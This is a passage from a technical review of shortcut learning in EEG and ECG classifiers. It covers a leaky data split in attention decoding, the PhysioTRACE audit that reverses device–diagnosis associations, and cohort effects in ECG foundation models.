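Salmi and colleagues first trained a network on scalp maps of alpha power from the DTU dataset and ranked the channels by their scores. They then trained a second network on the raw signals of the highest-ranked channels. Average accuracy was 81.1% with all 64 channels, 79.2% with 32 and about 72.5% with 8. For the first person, the top channels were Fp2, P8, P7 and FC2. P7 and P8 are towards the back of the head, where one might look for the alpha rhythm of spatial attention, but Fp2 is directly above the right eye.

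The split makes these scores hard to trust. The researchers cut each 50-second trial into ten-second windows that overlap by half, then randomly assigned 80% of the windows to the training set. A window's two neighbours together cover it completely, so on average about half of the test windows would consist entirely of signal that is also in the training set. Salmi and colleagues removed eye artefacts and rescaled each channel within every trial, which should weaken both shortcuts, but rescaling doesn't remove differences in how a channel's power is spread over frequencies.

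The small loss with 32 channels is no evidence of a neural signal either, because a trial pattern present all over the scalp would also remain after half the electrodes were removed. The study also does not compare the selected channels with randomly chosen ones, which would show whether the ranking helped. The scores describe the first network, which received only alpha power, while the accuracies come from the second.

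Rotaru and colleagues' recordings would allow a more direct test than any attribution map of whether a decoder relies on gaze or attention. A researcher could train a direction decoder on the static-video trials and then apply it to the moving-video trials, where the eyes spend half of the time on the side opposite the attended voice. The decoder's output would change whenever the video crossed the middle of the screen if it relied on gaze, but only when the voices swapped sides if it relied on attention.

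## Reading the recording device or reference electrode instead of the diagnosis

An ECG machine or an EEG reference electrode affects the whole recording, so an attribution map may not show that a network uses one of them as a shortcut. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests for such shortcuts by reversing the association between recording condition and diagnosis in the test recordings and measuring how much worse a classifier does. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by 0.20 to 0.22 when the shortcut had been deliberately built into EEG recordings through the reference electrode. For two real ECG devices, the loss due to the association was 0.023 with one foundation model and 0.060 with another. The ECG losses may have little to do with the hardware, because the device is also associated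 with the year of recording and the kind of patient.

### What the features contain and what a classifier uses

A foundation model converts a recording into a list of numbers, called features, and researchers often train only a linear classifier on these features to predict the diagnosis. To test whether the features also identify the recording device, they train a second classifier, called a probe, to predict the device from the same features. If the probe succeeds, the features contain information about the device, but the diagnostic classifier may not use it.

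Suppose there are two features: a, which rises with the disease, and b, which is 1 for one device and 0 for the other. A probe that reads b always identifies the device correctly. A diagnostic classifier that computes 2a doesn't use b, but one that computes 2a + b does. The probe is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy can't show whether a classifier uses b.

Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, trained probes on five foundation models to distinguish the public 88-person dementia dataset from a Korean hospital's recordings. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five models, and about 0.5 when the dataset labels were shuffled. This is less surprising given that the two datasets had gone through different filters and only one had its voltages rescaled. But for one of the models, making the inputs more alike didn't remove the difference.

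Zare concludes only that the features reveal which dataset a recording came from, not that the site or the population causes the difference. The result isn't evidence of a diagnostic shortcut, because each diagnostic classifier was trained and tested within a single dataset. On the Korean recordings, all five models distinguished normal ageing, mild impairment and dementia less well than simple hand-designed features did (AUROC of 0.527 to 0.677, against 0.734).

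Another common check is to train a classifier on recordings made under one condition and test it on recordings made under another. This can miss a shortcut. If every training recording has the same reference electrode, the reference can't predict the diagnosis, so the classifier won't learn to use it. The shortcut arises only when the training data mix several references and one of them is correlated with the disease. A classifier can also do badly under a new condition for reasons other than a shortcut, such as a noisier signal.

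Mussabayeva and colleagues compared the two checks across several models. On EEG responses to flashing letters, the models whose features carried the most information about the recording condition performed worst under new conditions. They report the opposite pattern for recording sites in PTB-XL, the ECG collection used in the planted-noise study.

That reversal depends on a single model, which had almost no information about the site and an AUROC of only 0.706 on new sites. Of the other six, the four with little site information scored 0.886 to 0.894, and the two with the most scored 0.859 and 0.874. So the evidence that the relation changes direction is weak. Even so, neither check can replace a test of reliance, because neither examines a classifier that has had the chance to learn the shortcut.

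### The four steps of the audit

The audit starts with a probe. Its score is the average gain, in bits, over guessing from how common each condition is:

LPI = (1/N) · Σ_i log₂ [ q(u_i | h_i) / q_0(u_i) ]

LPI stands for linear provenance information. u_i is the true condition of recording i, h_i are its features, q is the probability the probe assigns to that condition, and q_0 is the condition's frequency in the training data. With three equally common references, q_0 is 1/3. If the probe assigns the correct reference a probability of 0.9, the gain is log₂ 2.7, or about 1.43 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58. The verdict does not depend on this score.

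For the stress test, the researchers train two linear classifiers to predict the diagnosis from the same features. The exposed classifier trains on data in which the condition goes with the diagnosis. The control classifier trains on the same features, weighted so that condition and diagnosis are independent. After training, both stay fixed, and the researchers change only how much each test recording counts:

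weight = (desired share of this diagnosis and condition) / (actual share)

Suppose a test set has 40 patients and 10 healthy people recorded on device A, and 10 patients and 40 healthy people recorded on device B. Weighting each person in the groups of 40 by 1/4 and each person in the groups of 10 by 4 reverses the association between device and diagnosis without changing any recording. The weighted counts are then 10 patients and 40 healthy people on device A, and 40 patients and 10 healthy people on device B. Each device and each diagnosis still has a total weight of 50.

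The result of the stress test is the excess vulnerability:

G = D(exposed) − D(control), where D = AUROC(aligned) − AUROC(reversed)

In one run of the EEG audit, the exposed classifier scored 0.828 on test recordings with the same association as its training data ("aligned") and 0.599 on recordings with that association reversed. The control scored 0.768 in both conditions. This gives G = 0.229 − 0 = 0.229, or 0.228 from the unrounded scores.

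The control matters because AUROC can fall without any shortcut. If the patients recorded on device A are more severely ill, even a classifier that uses no shortcut will recognise them more easily, so it will do better when most of the patients come from device A and worse after the reversal. Subtracting D(control) removes this effect to the extent that both classifiers share it.

If G is too small or not clearly above zero, the verdict is "no reliance" and the audit stops. Otherwise the researchers look for a direction in the training data's features that varies with the recording condition, and remove it from every recording's features. Like removing the planted plateau from an ECG network's hidden layer, this could also remove useful information.

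The last step is to decide whether to accept the removal. It must reduce G more than removing any of a set of random directions does, and it must not lower ordinary accuracy by much. The researchers set the maximum AUROC loss in advance, at 0.02 for the EEG audit and 0.01 for the ECG audit, and require the pessimistic end of the confidence interval to stay within that limit.

### A shortcut built from the reference electrode

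Every EEG channel is a voltage difference from a reference, so researchers can change the reference after the recording by subtraction. The recorded values then change, but the brain activity they come from is the same. Suppose four electrodes read 5, 1, 3 and −1 microvolts relative to the ears. Relative to their average of 2, they read 3, −1, 1 and −3. Relative to the second electrode, they read 4, 0, 2 and −2.

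Mussabayeva and colleagues used the choice of reference to create a shortcut whose effect they could know exactly. They took clinical EEGs labelled normal or abnormal from the public NMT collection and computed three versions of each, one relative to the average of all electrodes, one to Cz at the top of the head, and one to the linked ears. Then they trained small networks to produce features, using two training methods with five random starts for each.

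The classifier exposed to the shortcut was trained on data in which one EEG reference was associated with the abnormal class. The reported proportions imply that 90% of the recordings with that reference were abnormal, compared with 30% of those with the other two. Each of the three references was used as the shortcut in turn.

The table shows the average AUROC on the 185 test recordings for one of the training methods. The last column gives the share of recordings whose predicted class depended on the reference.

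| Classifier | Aligned | Independent | Reversed | Class depends on reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 13.8% |
| Exposed | 0.836 | 0.732 | 0.611 | 44.5% |
| Exposed, two random dimensions removed | 0.832 | 0.728 | 0.609 | 43.8% |
| Exposed, two reference dimensions removed | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 15.3% |

G was 0.225 for this training method and 0.197 for the other. For one normal recording, the exposed classifier gave a 76% probability of abnormality with the average reference, 14% with Cz and 19% with linked ears. The control's probabilities for that recording were all between 32% and 36%.

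Two dimensions are enough because there are three versions of each recording. For every recording, the researchers subtracted the average features of the three versions from the features of each version. The three differences add up to zero, so any two determine the third. Averaging these differences over the training recordings gives the two dimensions without using the diagnoses.

After the removal, a newly trained probe identified the reference 36% of the time, down from 92% and close to the 33% expected by chance. Classifiers trained on a single reference were about as accurate as before, both on that reference and on the others. The removed dimensions therefore did not help with the diagnosis itself. Training classifiers on one reference and testing them on another would not, on its own, have revealed that the exposed classifier depended on those dimensions.

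This is good evidence that the audit works, but only in the easiest possible case, because the three versions of a recording differ only in their reference. The experiment doesn't show how often a reference coincides with a diagnosis in real datasets. No recording appears in both the training and test data, but the researchers can't confirm that the same is true of patients.

### Two ECG devices at one site

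Real collections don't contain the same heartbeat recorded on two machines. For the ECG audit, Mussabayeva and colleagues took 8,888 recordings from the two most common devices at one PTB-XL site. One device's recordings were 82% normal, and the other's were 29% normal. The team used features from ECGFounder, a foundation model pretrained on more than ten million ECGs, and from CLEF-Small, which reads only one lead. They kept all of each patient's recordings on the same side of the split.

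The direction to remove is harder to find here because one device recorded many more sick people, so a probe trained to recognise the device would partly learn to recognise disease. The researchers therefore subtracted the average features of each diagnosis before training a probe to tell the devices apart.

| | ECGFounder | CLEF-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed classifier, AUROC aligned / reversed | 0.943 / 0.878 | 0.903 / 0.790 |
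| Control classifier, AUROC aligned / reversed | 0.936 / 0.895 | 0.884 / 0.831 |
| G | 0.023 | 0.060 |
| G after removing one direction | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Change in ordinary AUROC | −0.004 | −0.039 |
| Verdict on the removal | Accepted | Refused |

For ECGFounder, G is small. It combines what the classifier gains from the shortcut with what it loses when the association is reversed. The exposed classifier beat the control by 0.007 on data with the usual association and did worse than the control by 0.017 after the reversal. Few hospitals would ever produce a complete reversal. The audit counts any value of 0.01 or more as reliance, so ECGFounder passes that threshold without a large practical effect.

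The control classifier itself lost 0.041, more than G. Differences in how ill the patients were could explain this, but the control may also respond somewhat to the device. G leaves out whatever the two classifiers share, so a low G doesn't show that a classifier is unaffected by the device. Removing the direction made both classifiers' scores almost flat across all the associations tested.

That removal eliminated 91% of G for ECGFounder, more than removing any of 100 random directions did. A new probe could still identify the device slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.589. The researchers don't consider this a failure, because they want to stop the classifier from relying on the device, and erasing every trace of it could also erase real differences between patients.

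In CLEF-Small, removing the direction reduced G by 63% but lowered AUROC by 0.039, nearly four times the limit. The exposed classifier then did better on the reversed association (0.847) than on the aligned one (0.805), which suggests that the removal took out some diagnostic information along with the device information.

How well a probe decodes the recording device from a model's features is a poor guide to how much a classifier relies on the device. Within each diagnosis, the device was easier to decode from ECGFounder's features (AUROC 0.959) than from CLEF-Small's (0.897), but the classifier on CLEF-Small's features relied on it more than twice as much.

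Two devices at another site had nearly the same proportion of normal recordings, and G was 0.00007. A value this small was almost inevitable, because an exposed classifier trained on data with hardly any association is almost identical to the control. But it does show that the reweighting alone doesn't create a large G.

### What "device" stands for

Mussabayeva and colleagues say they didn't isolate the effect of the hardware. In PTB-XL, the device is also associated with the era, the hospital's workflow and the mix of patients. A patient's diagnosis, age and sex alone predicted the device with an AUROC of 0.750, and adding the year of recording raised this to 0.839. ECGFounder's features reached 0.959, so they contain more information about the device than these four variables do, but the additional information could still come from other differences between the patients.

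A classifier using only age, sex and year, without any ECG data, had a G of 0.061, higher than that of the classifier using ECGFounder's features. When the researchers included only recordings from 1990 to 1999, a period with recordings from both devices, ECGFounder's G fell to 0.014.

On recordings whose labels a person had checked, ECGFounder's value fell to 0.002, well below the threshold for reliance, and CLEF-Small's fell to 0.006. This is possibly because some of the unchecked labels came from the machines' own software, which would tie the label directly to the device. But the checked subset has only 3,147 recordings, with as few as seven in one of the test groups, so the drop may also reflect which patients are in it. Either way, the accepted removal for ECGFounder is not good evidence that the classifier had learned to recognise a machine.

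### Cohorts, machines and hospitals in other ECG studies

Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff recently trained a network to identify the source of 70,075 ECGs from four Danish cohorts and the UK Biobank. It was right 93.4% of the time, although its F1 score of 77.1% suggests that it did much worse on the smaller cohorts. The researchers could not trace this ability to the device, the software, or the patients' age, sex and other illnesses.

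Pooling the cohorts inflated results only when the outcome was both unevenly distributed between cohorts and difficult to predict from the ECG. Information about the cohort adds little when predicting sex, which is easy to predict from the ECG, but it helps more with diabetes, which is hard to predict and more common in one cohort.

The audits in *PhysioTRACE* fit this pattern. With the association removed from the test data, the control classifier's AUROC was 0.914 for ECGFounder, 0.856 for CLEF-Small and about 0.77 for the EEG networks, while G was 0.023, 0.060 and about 0.2, respectively. The exposed classifier relied more on the recording condition when the diagnosis was harder. However, there are only three cases, and the association was stronger in the EEG data, which could also explain the higher G there.

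The recording device can serve as a shortcut only if it is also associated with the diagnosis, which is easy to check when the hospital has kept records of its machines. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* reports a model for predicting heart attacks from the ECG machine's location, software version and cart number, without the ECG itself. Its AUROC was 0.495, which is no better than chance, so these details offered no obvious shortcut in that dataset, even if a network could have decoded them from the ECG.

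Learning to recognise a recording's source can harm a model even when the source doesn't predict the label. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on about five million ECGs from four cohorts: two American, one Brazilian and one Chinese. The network learned to give similar features to recordings of the same patient and different features to recordings of different patients. When a training batch mixes cohorts, the network can separate many of the patients just by recognising their cohorts.

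Khattak and colleagues then trained classifiers on features from the Boston cohort and tested them elsewhere. The AUROC for recognising sex was 0.939 in Boston but 0.600 in Brazil. For detecting a weakly pumping heart, it was 0.894 in Boston and 0.581 in Shanghai. The average error in estimating age was 8 years in Boston and 24 in Brazil.

Taking each training batch from a single cohort remedied this, because recognising the cohort no longer helped. The AUROC rose to 0.935 for sex in Brazil and to 0.965 for a weak heart in Shanghai, while the scores in Boston hardly changed. Shin and colleagues used the same idea when they took all the wrong answers for their speech decoder from the same trial.

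The original network had failed on two cohorts used in its pretraining, but its AUROC for sex was already 0.974 on the UK Biobank and 0.937 on PTB-XL, which were not used. This makes sense if pretraining had led the network to represent the Boston, Brazilian and Chinese recordings differently, so that a classifier trained on the Boston features didn't work on the other two. This differs from the diagnostic shortcuts that *PhysioTRACE* tests for, because all the classifier's training data came from one cohort.

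Researchers usually find such failures by testing a model on a source that contributed no training data. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) reports that ordinary cross-validation overestimates how well ECG classifiers will do at new sources, while leaving out one whole source at a time gives nearly unbiased estimates.

Some ECG models do well in such tests. *Artificial intelligence enhanced electrocardiogram models* (2026) describes an independent comparison of models from Korea, the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands for detecting a weakly pumping heart. Their AUROCs on 1,203 patients ranged from 0.83 to 0.93. Karabayir and Akbilgic (2025), in *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence*, conclude more broadly from the published literature that ECG models are highly generalisable.

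These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ECG models mostly recognise recording devices. But a high AUROC at a new hospital is weaker evidence than it looks. If everyone there is recorded on the same device, a classifier that responds to the device may add the same amount to every score, which changes neither the ranking of patients nor the AUROC. The shift only shows when a hospital mixes devices or uses a fixed threshold to decide who has the disease.

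### From hospital machines to portable recorders

Portable devices are a more demanding test, because they usually record only one lead. In *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) trained seven published foundation models to make diagnoses from twelve-lead hospital ECGs, then applied them without further training to recordings from a handheld device and an adhesive patch. The AUROC ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 on the handheld device and from 0.48 to 0.70 on the patch.

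This does not prove that the models had relied on the hospital machines, because the portable recordings also differ in the number of leads, the position of the electrodes and the amount of noise. When Coppola and colleagues removed leads from hospital ECGs and changed nothing else, the models lost an average of 12 to 35 points of AUROC, depending on the model and the leads that remained.

Six of the seven models need twelve inputs, so the researchers filled the missing leads with zeros. The patch's lead doesn't correspond to any standard lead, and the result depended heavily on which input received its signal. With the same recording, ECGFounder's AUROC was 0.52 with the signal in one position and 0.74 in another.

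Coppola and colleagues also built their own model, RELAY, which processes only the leads that are present. It reached an AUROC of 0.876 on the handheld device and 0.815 on the patch. Filling missing leads with zeros instead of leaving them out lowered the AUROC by about 6 points in a controlled comparison between versions of RELAY. So at least part of the loss on portable devices comes from how a model handles missing leads.

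Thresholds transferred even worse than rankings. The researchers chose a threshold for atrial fibrillation that gave 90% specificity on twelve-lead data, so 10% of people without the condition would get a false alarm. On the portable recordings, four of the seven models raised an alarm for nearly everyone. RELAY did better, but still raised a false alarm for 59% of the handheld recordings without atrial fibrillation. A hospital that switches devices would have to set the threshold again even if the model had no shortcut.

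### Cues without a place on the map

Some equipment does leave traces at specific points in the signal. *CADENCE* (2026), a study of the features inside an ECG foundation model, describes a feature that responds to the sharp spike a pacemaker produces before each QRS complex. The spike is proper evidence for paced rhythm, but it would be a shortcut if a network used it to predict heart failure because people with pacemakers often have that too. An attribution map with high relevance on the spikes could reveal the shortcut to someone who wasn't looking for it.

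The reference electrode is different because it changes every channel at every moment. The four electrodes from before read (5, 1, 3, −1) relative to the ears and (3, −1, 1, −3) relative to their average. A classifier that adds up the channels gets 8 for the ear reference and 0 for the average reference, so it can tell the two apart. With gradient times input, the relevance scores are the voltages themselves, and the map for the ear reference highlights the first electrode because its voltage is the highest. A reader might look for an eye movement or a brain region there, although the cue is the sum of all the channels.

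The audit would detect this shortcut from a record of which reference each recording used, even if nobody knew where the shortcut was or what it looked like. The recorded condition can be as vague as the name of a cohort, so the audit would work on the Danish and British ECGs although nobody knows what the network detects in them. But it can't test a condition that nobody recorded, such as a technician's habit of placing the chest electrodes slightly too high.

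The audit also requires test recordings for every combination of condition and diagnosis, because reweighting can't correct for a combination with no recordings. It therefore can't be used on several of the shortcuts in earlier experiments. In the picture-viewing experiment, each class had its own block, so there are no recordings of someone viewing a panda during the piano block. Similarly, a patient with dementia has no healthy recordings, and the target for the left fist never appeared on the right.

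Researchers can sometimes create the missing combinations from existing recordings. Pahde and colleagues added the plateau to ECGs of people without a thickened heart muscle, and researchers can change the reference of an EEG. Otherwise, they need new recordings that mix the conditions from the start.
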